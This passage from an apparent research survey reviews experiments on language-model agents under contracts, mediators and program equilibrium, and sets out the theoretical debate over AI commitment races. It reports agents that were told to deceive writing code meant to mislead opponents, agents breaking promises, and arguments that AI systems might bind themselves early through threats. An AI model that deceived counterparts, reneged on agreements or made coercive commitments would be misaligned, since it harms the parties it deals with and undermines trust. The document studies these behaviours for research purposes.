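Even these older models could mostly follow the logic, though programs that behaved randomly were harder to predict. The task was also easier than DupocBot's, because the opponent was always the same simple program. A model deciding whether to cooperate has to predict how the other program will respond to its own program, which may in turn depend on what it predicts.

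Cooperation can survive a fair number of errors. Suppose a model reads each opponent's program, cooperates if it judges the opponent to be a conditional cooperator and otherwise defects. It correctly identifies a conditional cooperator with probability *r* and mistakes a disguised defector for one with probability *e*. With the payoffs above, two such models that make independent errors each have an expected payoff of 2*r*. A disguised defector's expected payoff against such a model is 3*e*, so it does better only if *e* is above 2*r*/3. If *r* is 0.88, the defector would have to fool the model more than about 59% of the time. The benchmark doesn't show whether a defector could do this, because its programs weren't written to deceive a language model.

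### Programs that models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two copies of Kimi K2 play games against each other over ten stages. At every stage, each copy wrote a Python program that played ten turns of a game and could read the other program's code while running. Before writing its next program, each copy saw the other's previous code and the results. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains one point, and the other player loses two.

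All three versions of the instructions told the model to maximize its score, but one also told it to avoid deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and another told it to deceive when that would help. GPT-4o classified the resulting programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead. Deception therefore came largely from the instructions, and the deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents.

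Cooperation did not reliably prevail in the long run when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximize their score took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It is also doubtful that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy requires repeated turns but no access to code. A one-turn game would have been a better test of program equilibrium, because a program could then respond only to the other program's text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that they studied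 only two games between two players, that they assumed perfect transparency, and that the models had probably seen a lot of writing about these strategies in training.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, o4-mini, to read one agent's program and write the other agent's program in response. The two programs then play, and the model revises the program it wrote using the scores and any error messages. The agents take turns doing this, and the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest total score. In three simple coordination games, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In a task where two agents had to collect food together, their scores fluctuated and fell in the later stages.

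Both players received the same payoff in the three coordination games, and the food task was also fully cooperative, so neither agent had a reason to deceive the other. The model read the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished program does not read that code and would continue as before if it changed. The method adapts a program to one fixed opponent, whereas a conditional commitment has to specify how it would respond to other programs the opponent might run.

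### Strategies written in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player submits a strategy in ordinary English instead of code. A language model reads both strategies and decides whether the first player splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Glass points out that people seldom see the source code of organizations or other people, and more often have a description of how they behave.

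Nine strategies played every pairing in both roles. Mirror, which shares with a player if and only if that player would share with it, scored highest with 59.1 points. A strategy that always shares earned 48.1, and one that always takes earned 40.4. The ranking depends partly on the payoffs. Glass assumes that each extra unit of money is worth less than the last, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

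When two Mirrors play each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, as with two DupocBots, so their strategies allow them either to both share or to both take. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge, because the strategy itself doesn't determine the outcome. A more suspicious judge could have read the same two documents and decided that both players should take.

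Two agents that each used their own model as the judge would therefore need those models to agree. Glass's evidence suggests they mostly would. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. But 18 of the 81 decisions were trivial, because they came from strategies that always share or always take. The judge also carried out each decision, so no player could submit a generous strategy and then keep the money.

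### Which part of an agent is committed

In a program game, the submitted program determines everything the player does. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on its code, its prompt and the model's weights, so a commitment that fixes only one of them may leave the principal free to change the others.

The weights are the hardest part to read. Lin and colleagues give two reasons one neural network cannot simply take another's weights as input. A network may have billions of weights, and a second network large enough to process them would be even harder for the first to process. Reordering a network's internal units also changes its list of weights without changing what the network does, so very different lists can produce the same behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and language models, and hope that research into models' internal workings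 will help narrow it.

CliqueBot's method of checking that two files are identical still works on weights, because it doesn't require understanding either file. If two agents use the same published model, they could confirm this by comparing hashes on attested hardware. Their prompts would normally differ, for example because one agent is buying and the other selling. In Tennenholtz's general construction, all players submit the same program, which looks up which player it is acting for. A buyer and seller could similarly agree on one prompt that covers both roles. Each would still have to supply private facts, such as the buyer's highest price, and a principal could hide new instructions among them.

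*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) gives each player a fixed model and treats the player's choice of prompt as its strategy. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own. A prompt is short and anyone can read it, but its effect depends on the model. In Sajja and Zimmermann's ContractSim, agents sometimes broke contracts unprovoked even when their prompts discouraged it. A seller who could verify the buyer's prompt would still have to measure how the buyer's model responds to it.

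Ordinary code runs as written, but it commits an agent only on the decisions the code controls. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, each program was fixed for ten turns, but the model that wrote it could write a different one for the next stage. If the code calls a language model to decide what to do, anyone trying to predict the result still has to study the model.

A principal can avoid much of this problem by putting a small, readable program between the model and its actions, like the line of code that blocks every payment above $16,000. Another agent can prove what such a program will do, whatever the model's weights are. The program could also make a conditional commitment, such as releasing a deposit only if the other side's program releases one on the same terms. The model would still make any choice that the program doesn't determine.

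Some conditional commitments don't require the agents to read each other's programs. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, argue that making agents reveal their source code or commitment strategies may be impractical. In their alternative, each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the plan binds everyone; otherwise each agent acts freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, proposing cooperation and then committing to it is an equilibrium, because neither player is bound to cooperate unless the other is too. The agents must agree on specific actions, and something outside them must enforce the plan.

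## How language-model agents behave under binding contracts

Nothing enforced the contracts in Sajja and Zimmermann's ContractSim, and agents often broke them. In other experiments, the game's code has enforced contracts by collecting the penalties. These experiments test whether agents will agree to a useful contract and respond sensibly to it.

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of language-model agents, mainly GPT-4, under binding contracts. In one game, two shops sell coconuts at either a low or a high price. Each earns $20 if both choose low and $10 if both choose high. If they differ, the shop with the high price earns $30 and the other earns nothing. One agent could propose a contract requiring any shop with a high price to pay the other a penalty. GPT-4 proposed $15. A shop that broke this contract while the other kept it would earn $30 − $15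 = $15, less than the $20 it would earn by complying. Any penalty above $10 would have made complying more profitable.

Contracts raised total earnings by 200% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two shops set prices, by 40% in a game where players contribute to a common fund, and by 33% in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if few remain nearby. The first figure is puzzling, because the shops' total would only double, a 100% increase, if both moved from high prices to low ones. The samples were also small, with ten runs of each simple game and five of each version of Harvest.

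The agents in the main tests chose only the size of the payment. When Yan and colleagues let agents decide more of the terms in Harvest, the agents did worse. Flashbots, the sponsor, reports in its summary, *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games*, that GPT-4 sometimes agreed to a contract that penalized picking nearby apples, then picked them and paid the penalty. GPT-3 and Claude agents declined contracts more often.

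### Choosing a mediator or a contract

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They used four social dilemmas, in which players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if all had cooperated:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0.
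- In a public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains 2 points and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

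Tewolde and colleagues told six contestants to maximize their own points. The contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Besides the plain games, the researchers tested repetition with the same partner, reputation with changing partners, mediators, and payment contracts.

A mediator is a program that players can let move for them. Each agent first proposed a mediator, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each agent could then delegate its move to the winning mediator or play for itself. The agents chose contracts in the same way, but a contract took effect only if every player signed.

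One mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2, while defecting earns only 1 because the mediator then defects too. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating gives the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is sometimes better. The mediator works like a copy of CliqueBot that both players can adopt. A mediator that cooperated even for a lone delegator would fail, because the other player could defect and earn 3.

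A payment contract changes the payoff from each action. Under one sample contract, a player who cooperates collects 5 points from the other, and a player who defects pays the other 8. These payments cancel out if both players choose the same action, but a player who defects alone pays 13 points in total. The table gives player 1's payoff.

| Player 1's action | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
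|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 13 |
| Defect, with contract | −10 | 1 |

With the contract in force, player 1 does better by cooperating whatever player 2 does. Any total payment over 1 point would have been enough. Another contract on the same sample ballot makes no sense for this game, because it charges 6 points for the first action and pays 11 for the second, which would reward defection.

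### How much the agents cooperated

Tewolde and colleagues scale payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The table shows the average payoffs in each game on this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
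| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, wider record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, nearly every model defected almost all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Contracts had the highest average, but much of their lead came from the three-player public goods game. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma they were barely ahead of mediators, and in the trust game repetition did better than either.

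These differences come from the models more than from the theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain full cooperation using mediators or contracts. They can also sustain it through repetition or the wider reputation record if the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also an equilibrium in every case, so we can't tell from the proof what real agents will do.

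Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at encouraging cooperation. Agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent games, and in one version also the records of the partner's earlier opponents. The extra information lowered cooperation. Agents even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This suggests that a principal can't count on its agent's good record to persuade strangers to trust it, although the test covered only three rounds of history and gave the agents no shared rule for judging one another.

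With contracts, one good proposal was often enough, because the agents could all vote for it. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models proposed contracts that achieved the equivalent only 50% to 67% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to good mediators, which explains why mediators scored lower than contracts.

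The average payoff can be high even when one agent does badly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point everyone gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's figure has a large uncertainty (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts. The right to decline a contract protects an agent only if the agent can predict how everyone will behave under it.

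Contracts can also complicate an easy problem. In the Stag Hunt, two players both do best if they cooperate, and neither has a reason to defect if the other cooperates. Average payoffs were 3.67 with no mechanism and 4.33 with contracts, but at least 4.71 with every other mechanism. Contracts helped every model except GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

### What selection changed

The last column of the table shows which models would remain if users kept switching to those that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and increased the shares of the more successful ones at each of 1,000 steps. In the plain games, this drove out the more cooperative models. When the games had repetition, mediators or contracts, it drove out the models that played badly, and cooperation became almost complete.

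No model learned anything in this calculation, so it shows only that each mechanism rewarded the models that used it well. Once the weaker players were gone, repetition worked about as well as contracts and needed no enforcement, which narrows the case for binding devices. They are most useful when partners vary in quality or meet only once, as a house buyer and seller usually do.

The ranking of mechanisms may depend on the setting. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one good and need two others. An agent can take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen tested contracts with a 6-point penalty for breach, twice the value of one traded unit, alongside mediators and several other mechanisms. They found that mediators worked best as the number of disruptive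 agents in the market increased.

### A board game with delayed promises

The payment contracts in CoopEval are short lists of numbers. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) instead let agents negotiate in conversation about a longer task. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, the other with 14 blue and 2 green, and nearly all the squares are red or blue. Players who reach the goal get 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left, and those who don't get nothing.

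In the main version, players promise to pay for a certain number of each other's later moves instead of swapping chips, but they can refuse when the time comes. On boards that Wyse and colleagues call mutually dependent, each player needs two chips from the other. If both take a shortest route of six moves and keep their promises, each finishes with 10 chips and 70 points. A player who has already received its two chips can refuse to pay for the other's moves and finish with 80 points, leaving the other stranded with 0.

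Six models instructed to be selfish played against copies of themselves. When no contract was available, they broke 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then gave the players up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before anyone moved. They tested three forms:

- In a programmatic trading contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. A judge, the model Qwen3-235B, turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must accept it. The game then transfers each chip automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
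- In a natural-language trading contract, the players negotiate over the same things, but the game keeps their conversation in place of a list. At every move, the judge rereads the conversation and decides whether the contract covers that move.
- In a points contract, each player promises the other between 0 and 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. The game makes the transfer at the end.

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmatic trading contract and only 46% with a natural-language one. Across all boards, points contracts barely changed the completion rate, which was 62% with them and 60% without a contract. These contracts gave players a reason to help each other finish but didn't make anyone hand over a chip.

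### Why natural language did worse

The judge seems to have rarely misread the conversations, so its errors probably don't explain this result. Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes among 1,155 moves that the judge had approved. Their check could not catch moves that the judge had wrongly refused, but these were probably uncommon too, because in a version of the game with immediate swaps, players made almost the same number of moves under both kinds of trading contract, about 2.6 per game.

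Both forms of contract also covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player. Since each player needed two, most pairs still had to make further deals during play. Agents proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 under programmatic contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language ones. When agents turned down a deal, they cited their existing contract 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under programmatic ones. Agents with natural-language contracts seem to have assumed that the conversation had settled more than it had.

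Such gaps arise easily. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the first offer included a red chip for a square that was actually blue. A later offer covered two squares for the blue player but left out another red square on its route, which would have stopped it from finishing. The blue player noticed and asked for that square as well. Such an omission is fairly easy to find in a list of squares, but a long conversation may leave both sides thinking they have a deal. Wyse and colleagues didn't test this directly, for example by showing the natural-language players a summary of what they had agreed.

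The results with immediate swaps support this explanation. Nobody needs to trust a promise when both chips change hands at once, so a contract offers little benefit. Natural-language contracts still lowered the joint score on mutually dependent boards, from 93% of the highest possible without a contract to 64% with one.

The comparison rests on few games, as each model played each of the 20 mutually dependent boards only once with each type of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played them five times. The contract types ranked in the same order when GPT-4.1's games were repeated, but its completion rate with natural-language contracts across all boards changed by 10 percentage points. Programmatic contracts also helped some models much more than others. Across all boards, completion rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for Qwen3-235B and from 26% to 68% for Qwen3-30B, but changed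 by at most four points for the other three models. None of the six was a leading model by the time the results came out, and stronger models might notice the gaps in a natural-language agreement.

### Who gained on unequal boards

On 40 of the boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player needed at least one red chip. Programmatic trading contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the red player's. This is odd because the red player had the stronger position and could have demanded more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that agents struggled to work out which squares to ask for, so they settled for balanced agreements. In 49% of cases on these boards, each side agreed to supply chips for the same number of squares as the other.

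Points contracts made it easier to bargain hard. In 39% of those on unequal boards, only one player was to receive anything. One GPT-4.1 agent in the red position opened by demanding all 20 of the other player's finishing points and ended with 18, promising nothing in return. Red players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. With GPT-4.1 in both seats, the red player gained a net 12.9 points from its contracts when each side could see the other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could.

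Players in these negotiations could still issue ultimatums without being bound by them. The red player had leverage because it could finish alone, just as a house buyer has more leverage after finding another house he likes.

### Contracts between trustworthy and untrustworthy partners

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with a model that kept its promises and with one that usually broke them. The table shows the mutually dependent boards, where the highest possible joint score is 140. The model named first opened the game. The second column shows the share of promises each model kept without a contract.

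| Pair | Promises kept, first and second model | Joint score, no contract | Natural-language contract | Programmatic trading contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78%, 100% | 130 | 97 | 120 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 100%, 70% | 134 | 74 | 120 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B | 27%, 0% | 8 | 43 | 101 |
| Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 6%, 79% | 55 | 79 | 114 |

Programmatic contracts greatly improved the scores of pairs that included Qwen3-30B. When GPT-4.1 opened against that model, it scored an average of 0 without a contract and 54 with one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 did slightly better without a contract, since they mostly kept their word anyway. This fits the seller's arithmetic for escrow, in which a deposit matters less when the other side is more reliable. An agent that insists on a contract with everyone may therefore lose some value with its more reliable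 partners.

### Choices the agents did not have

These agents could propose a commitment device, agree to it and respond to the incentives it created. Most did so without being trained to, and the stronger models did it well. But the experimenters decided in advance when the agents could bind themselves, whose consent they needed and whether enforcement would work.

In both CoopEval and CT-Bench, the agents agreed on a contract before play began, and everyone saw the result immediately. No agent could bind itself early or without the other's knowledge. The red player in CT-Bench always spoke first, and in points contracts it secured around 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where neither side had an advantage. Speaking first may therefore help, even though the opening offer was not binding.

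A contract also needed every player's agreement, and an agent that refused one played the original game, whereas Schelling's buyer could make his bet without asking the seller. Requiring consent rules out most threats, because the target of a threat has no reason to sign. The agents in CT-Bench accepted 86% of contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues deliberately left out of CoopEval commitments that one player makes alone and the other observes, because these don't resolve social dilemmas. Such commitments can win a game of Chicken, but CoopEval includes no such game. Its players mostly wanted the same outcome and needed a way to reach it, whereas each driver in Chicken wants to commit to going straight so that the other swerves.

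Finally, the players paid nothing for enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round whether to join a group whose members can pay to punish one another, and each would rather someone else paid. Ng and Shen report that ordinary models in that experiment contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while reasoning models contributed 27% to 63%. Enforcers can also be dishonest. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested their own protocol in a simulated town. They found that punished agents kept behaving as before and that a central host prevented crime only while the host was honest.

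## The view that commitment races cannot yet be staged

An experimenter could easily let agents bind themselves early and without each other's agreement, which neither CoopEval nor CT-Bench allowed. Sceptics doubt that this would produce the race that worried Kokotajlo, whose argument depends on how agents reason as well as what they can do.

### Why an agent would commit too early

The agents in *The Commitment Races problem* consider only expected consequences. When one faces a credible threat, it compares what it would lose by giving in with what it would lose by resisting, and ignores how unfair the threat is. Kokotajlo calls these agents "cowards" for this, and "bullies" because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating.

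Concern for reputation usually discourages agents from giving in to threats. A child who hands over his lunch money invites more bullying, so he may refuse even if refusing leaves him worse off today. But in some cases the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, that agents give in anyway.

The agent that binds itself first can largely dictate what the other does, and Kokotajlo thinks this can happen even when the agents meet repeatedly and reputation matters a lot. But an agent that waits can learn more before it fixes its demand. The agents would do better if they all waited, but each does better by committing while it can still influence the others. Kokotajlo concludes that they will commit much sooner than they otherwise would, when they know less and perhaps reason less well. To the objection that no intelligent agent would make such an obvious mistake, he replies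 that the agent may not yet be very intelligent when it commits.

An early commitment can do damage even if it isn't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness by different formulas from bargaining theory. Suppose they have 90 hours of computing time to divide, and get nothing if they fight. The first can use at most 45 hours, the second could use all 90, and each values every usable hour equally. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives them 45 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 30 hours for the first and 60 for the second. If the first has committed to the Nash solution and the second to Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand 105 hours between them, and each is bound to punish the other for demanding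 too much.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect more of them among AI systems. A system could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas few people can make themselves keep a resolution for life. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. Another objection is that a system gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and be harmless. Kokotajlo replies that we should hope so but not count on it. He was not certain that the problem was big, but by September 2020 he ranked it among the most important things to think about.

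### First on the clock and first in reasoning

In Schelling's examples, the first party to commit is the one who commits earlier in time. Kokotajlo uses "first" differently. Each agent learns about the others as it deliberates, and its choice depends on the commitments it has observed or predicted by the time it decides.

Suppose driver 1 decides on Monday and driver 2 on Tuesday, and neither sees the other's choice. If driver 1 knows driver 2 well enough to work out that driver 2 will go straight no matter what, driver 1 does best to swerve. Driver 2 comes first in the order of reasoning despite deciding later, because driver 1's choice depends on driver 2's but not vice versa.

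A driver can therefore weaken their own position just by working out what the other driver will do. If driver 2 expects driver 1 to do this calculation and swerve, driver 2 has good reason to be the sort of driver who always goes straight. Driver 2 would have less reason to do so if they knew that driver 1 never made such calculations. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes how this can tempt an agent with only a vague idea of its opponent to commit to aggression at once, for fear that further thought would give it a reason to yield.

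A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in a game of chicken could put on a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the driver commits to acting on what he already believes and hopes the other driver will notice and adjust.

A race to commit first in clock time needs only a binding device and a verification delay, and anyone can build both into a game. A race in the order of reasoning also needs agents that can predict each other, know that they can, and have some control over what they think about before deciding.

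### Whether updateless agents escape the race

An updateless agent follows whichever policy would have looked best before it learned anything about its present situation. In Soto's example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An ordinary agent keeps its money when it sees heads, and because the predictor foresees this, the agent gets nothing on tails. An updateless agent pays on heads, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450.

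The updateless agent pays because of how it makes decisions, not because a device forces it to. This seems to remove any need to hurry. When someone threatens the agent, it can work out what it would have committed to if it had considered such threats in advance, and then do that.

Kokotajlo was not reassured. He argues that becoming updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once", based on whatever the agent believes at that moment, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as early as possible. He once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

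Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented an earlier decision theory with similar aims, objected in a comment on Soto's post that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it will respond to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still use its starting beliefs to decide which facts its actions will depend on. If it lets its choice depend on the other driver's, it avoids crashes but others can exploit it. Otherwise, it may crash, though nobody can exploit it in that way. Soto argues that no rule gives the right answer for every set of starting beliefs.

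DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes a similar point about Chicken. Two updateless agents that each refuse to let the other's demand affect their own end up playing the simultaneous game. With the payoffs in the earlier table, going straight has the higher expected payoff for an agent that thinks the other is less than 20% likely to go straight. If both agents start from an estimate of 10%, each expects 0.4 from going straight and −0.1 from swerving. Both go straight and get −5 because their estimates were wrong, even though each reasoned correctly from its estimate.

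Some refinements deal with part of the problem. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that when agents become aware of a possibility they had never conceived of, they revise their starting beliefs and then reconsider their plans. DiGiovanni accepts that this would rescue an agent that had bound itself to one formula for fairness because it had not thought of another. A commenter on Soto's post suggested that agents should update on everything they work out but stay updateless about what they observe, so that thinking clearly would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto replied that other agents might not give up the apparent benefits of exploiting those who did this.

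Soto and DiGiovanni have the stronger argument. Updatelessness removes much of the reason to rush to commit in real time, and open-minded updatelessness prevents some careless commitments. But the agents' starting beliefs then determine who yields, and nothing in the theory ensures that those beliefs are compatible.

### Whether capable agents would reward early commitments

Yudkowsky also doubts that sensible agents would let anyone win a commitment race. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, he considers two people dividing $10, where he regards $5 each as fair. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then earn slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is less than a fair demand would earn. By the same rule, he would agree to a demand for $9 with a probability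 slightly below 5/9. The other person gains nothing by making the demand earlier, because the response depends only on its size.

When Yudkowsky's policy fails to deter a demand for $6, it yields about $3.33 on average, while always giving in would yield $4. The policy earns more than giving in only if it discourages enough people from making such demands.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents like this would probably be safe, but they differ from the agents he had described, which simply choose the best response to a demand that someone has already made. He is concerned about the systems that people will actually build. The standard theories of rational choice recommend best responses, and developers might build one of those theories into a system. A system might also pick up the idea early in its development and rush to make commitments before it had learned to reason better. In the same discussion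 he was optimistic overall and expected advanced AI systems to handle these conflicts better than people do, but he still treated the problem as one of his main priorities.

Soto objected that Yudkowsky's policy discourages a demand for $6 only if the other agent adjusts its demands to the policy. That agent could instead use the same tactic one level up, by punishing anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own, and expect Yudkowsky's agent to adjust. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents don't compete over who is more sophisticated, and that he would refuse anyone who tried. Soto pointed out that refusing leaves both sides worse off, and saw no reason why most superintelligent systems should share Yudkowsky's idea of fairness. Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence to settle the matter. Beating a copy of oneself at Go doesn't get easier with practice, because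 the copy improves too, and the same may be true of bargaining.

DiGiovanni adds that an agent following a fair policy refuses to adapt to other agents' demands, to avoid being exploited, but relies on them to adapt to its own. The policy solves the problem if nearly everyone adopts it, which is hard to guarantee when agents must commit before they can communicate. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones.

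*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), in which ASI means artificial superintelligence, denied that agents need to hurry. An agent's main deadline is when it simulates the other agent and sees what that agent has committed to. Until then, it can take as long as it likes to decide what to demand. Since each agent knows that the other is also choosing without seeing its opponent's commitment, both should choose moderate demands.

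The post also proposed mild punishments in case the demands overlap slightly. Suppose two agents dividing a pie each commit to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment reduces the other agent's share and so triggers more punishment, but the process settles with each agent getting 47%.

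The post's author began to doubt this the next day. In a note dated 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working and warned that an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to come under its influence. On 16 April, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post had dismissed the danger from an agent that turns itself into "a rock with an ultimatum", something too simple to negotiate with. But an agent could decide to yield only to rocks that had committed without realizing that anyone would yield to them. This would avoid some fights without encouraging more agents to become rocks, since the agent would not yield to any that did so in the hope of a reward. If agents reason like this, committing thoughtlessly can win after all. The author kept the punishment rule, but only to stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

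### What present experiments leave out

These arguments are all about how idealized agents would reason, and there are several reasons to think that an experiment with language models would test something else.

In some experiments, agents are bound only by what the prompt tells them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes "commitment devices" that only tell a model that the other party has signed a binding legal agreement with significant penalties. The prompt in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and states that an attack ends the game. It is an open question whether such a ranking gives an agent anything at stake. Code enforced the contracts in CoopEval, but the experimenters still decided what the agents could commit to and when, whereas Kokotajlo's agents find their own ways to bind themselves.

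But Schelling's house buyer also relied on other people to enforce his bet. If the software refuses to change a demand once an agent has locked it in, the agent is bound, whoever wrote the software. The objection therefore holds against experiments that only describe enforcement, but not against a race on the clock with a working lock. It is stronger against a race in the order of reasoning, because a lock fixes an agent's demand but doesn't control whether the agent's predictions about the other side influence that demand.

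Kokotajlo was also writing about systems that rewrite themselves, whereas a bargaining experiment normally leaves an agent's weights unchanged. Models can, however, write programs that act in their place. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models express their strategies as algorithms, then ran those algorithms in populations of hundreds. When the agents put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones. Such a program is a very limited successor, but it binds a model that cannot alter it after submitting it, which is enough to stage a race to commit first in clock time. It doesn't reproduce the situation Kokotajlo feared, in which an agent permanently restricts its own later thinking, because the model can still write a different program next time.

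### Copies and familiar games

Many experiments match a model against a copy of itself. Two copies with the same instructions tend to reach the same decision, so in Chicken they would often both swerve or both crash, whereas a race is supposed to decide which one swerves. Some models may also take the resemblance into account. A commenter on Tim Chan's research note *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) observed that some recent models mention superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners should expect to make the same choice. This seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies, but the commenter warned that other models might exploit them. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* mentions a preprint with a related claim in its title, "Similarity Signals Can Induce Cooperation". Copies are therefore the most favourable case for Yudkowsky's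 view, so peace between them would be weak evidence about agents that reason differently.

An experimenter can avoid this by pairing different models, though models from different developers may still behave alike. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found both similarities and differences across developers and generations. Its games include Chicken and a game in which two players demand shares of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands total more than 100.

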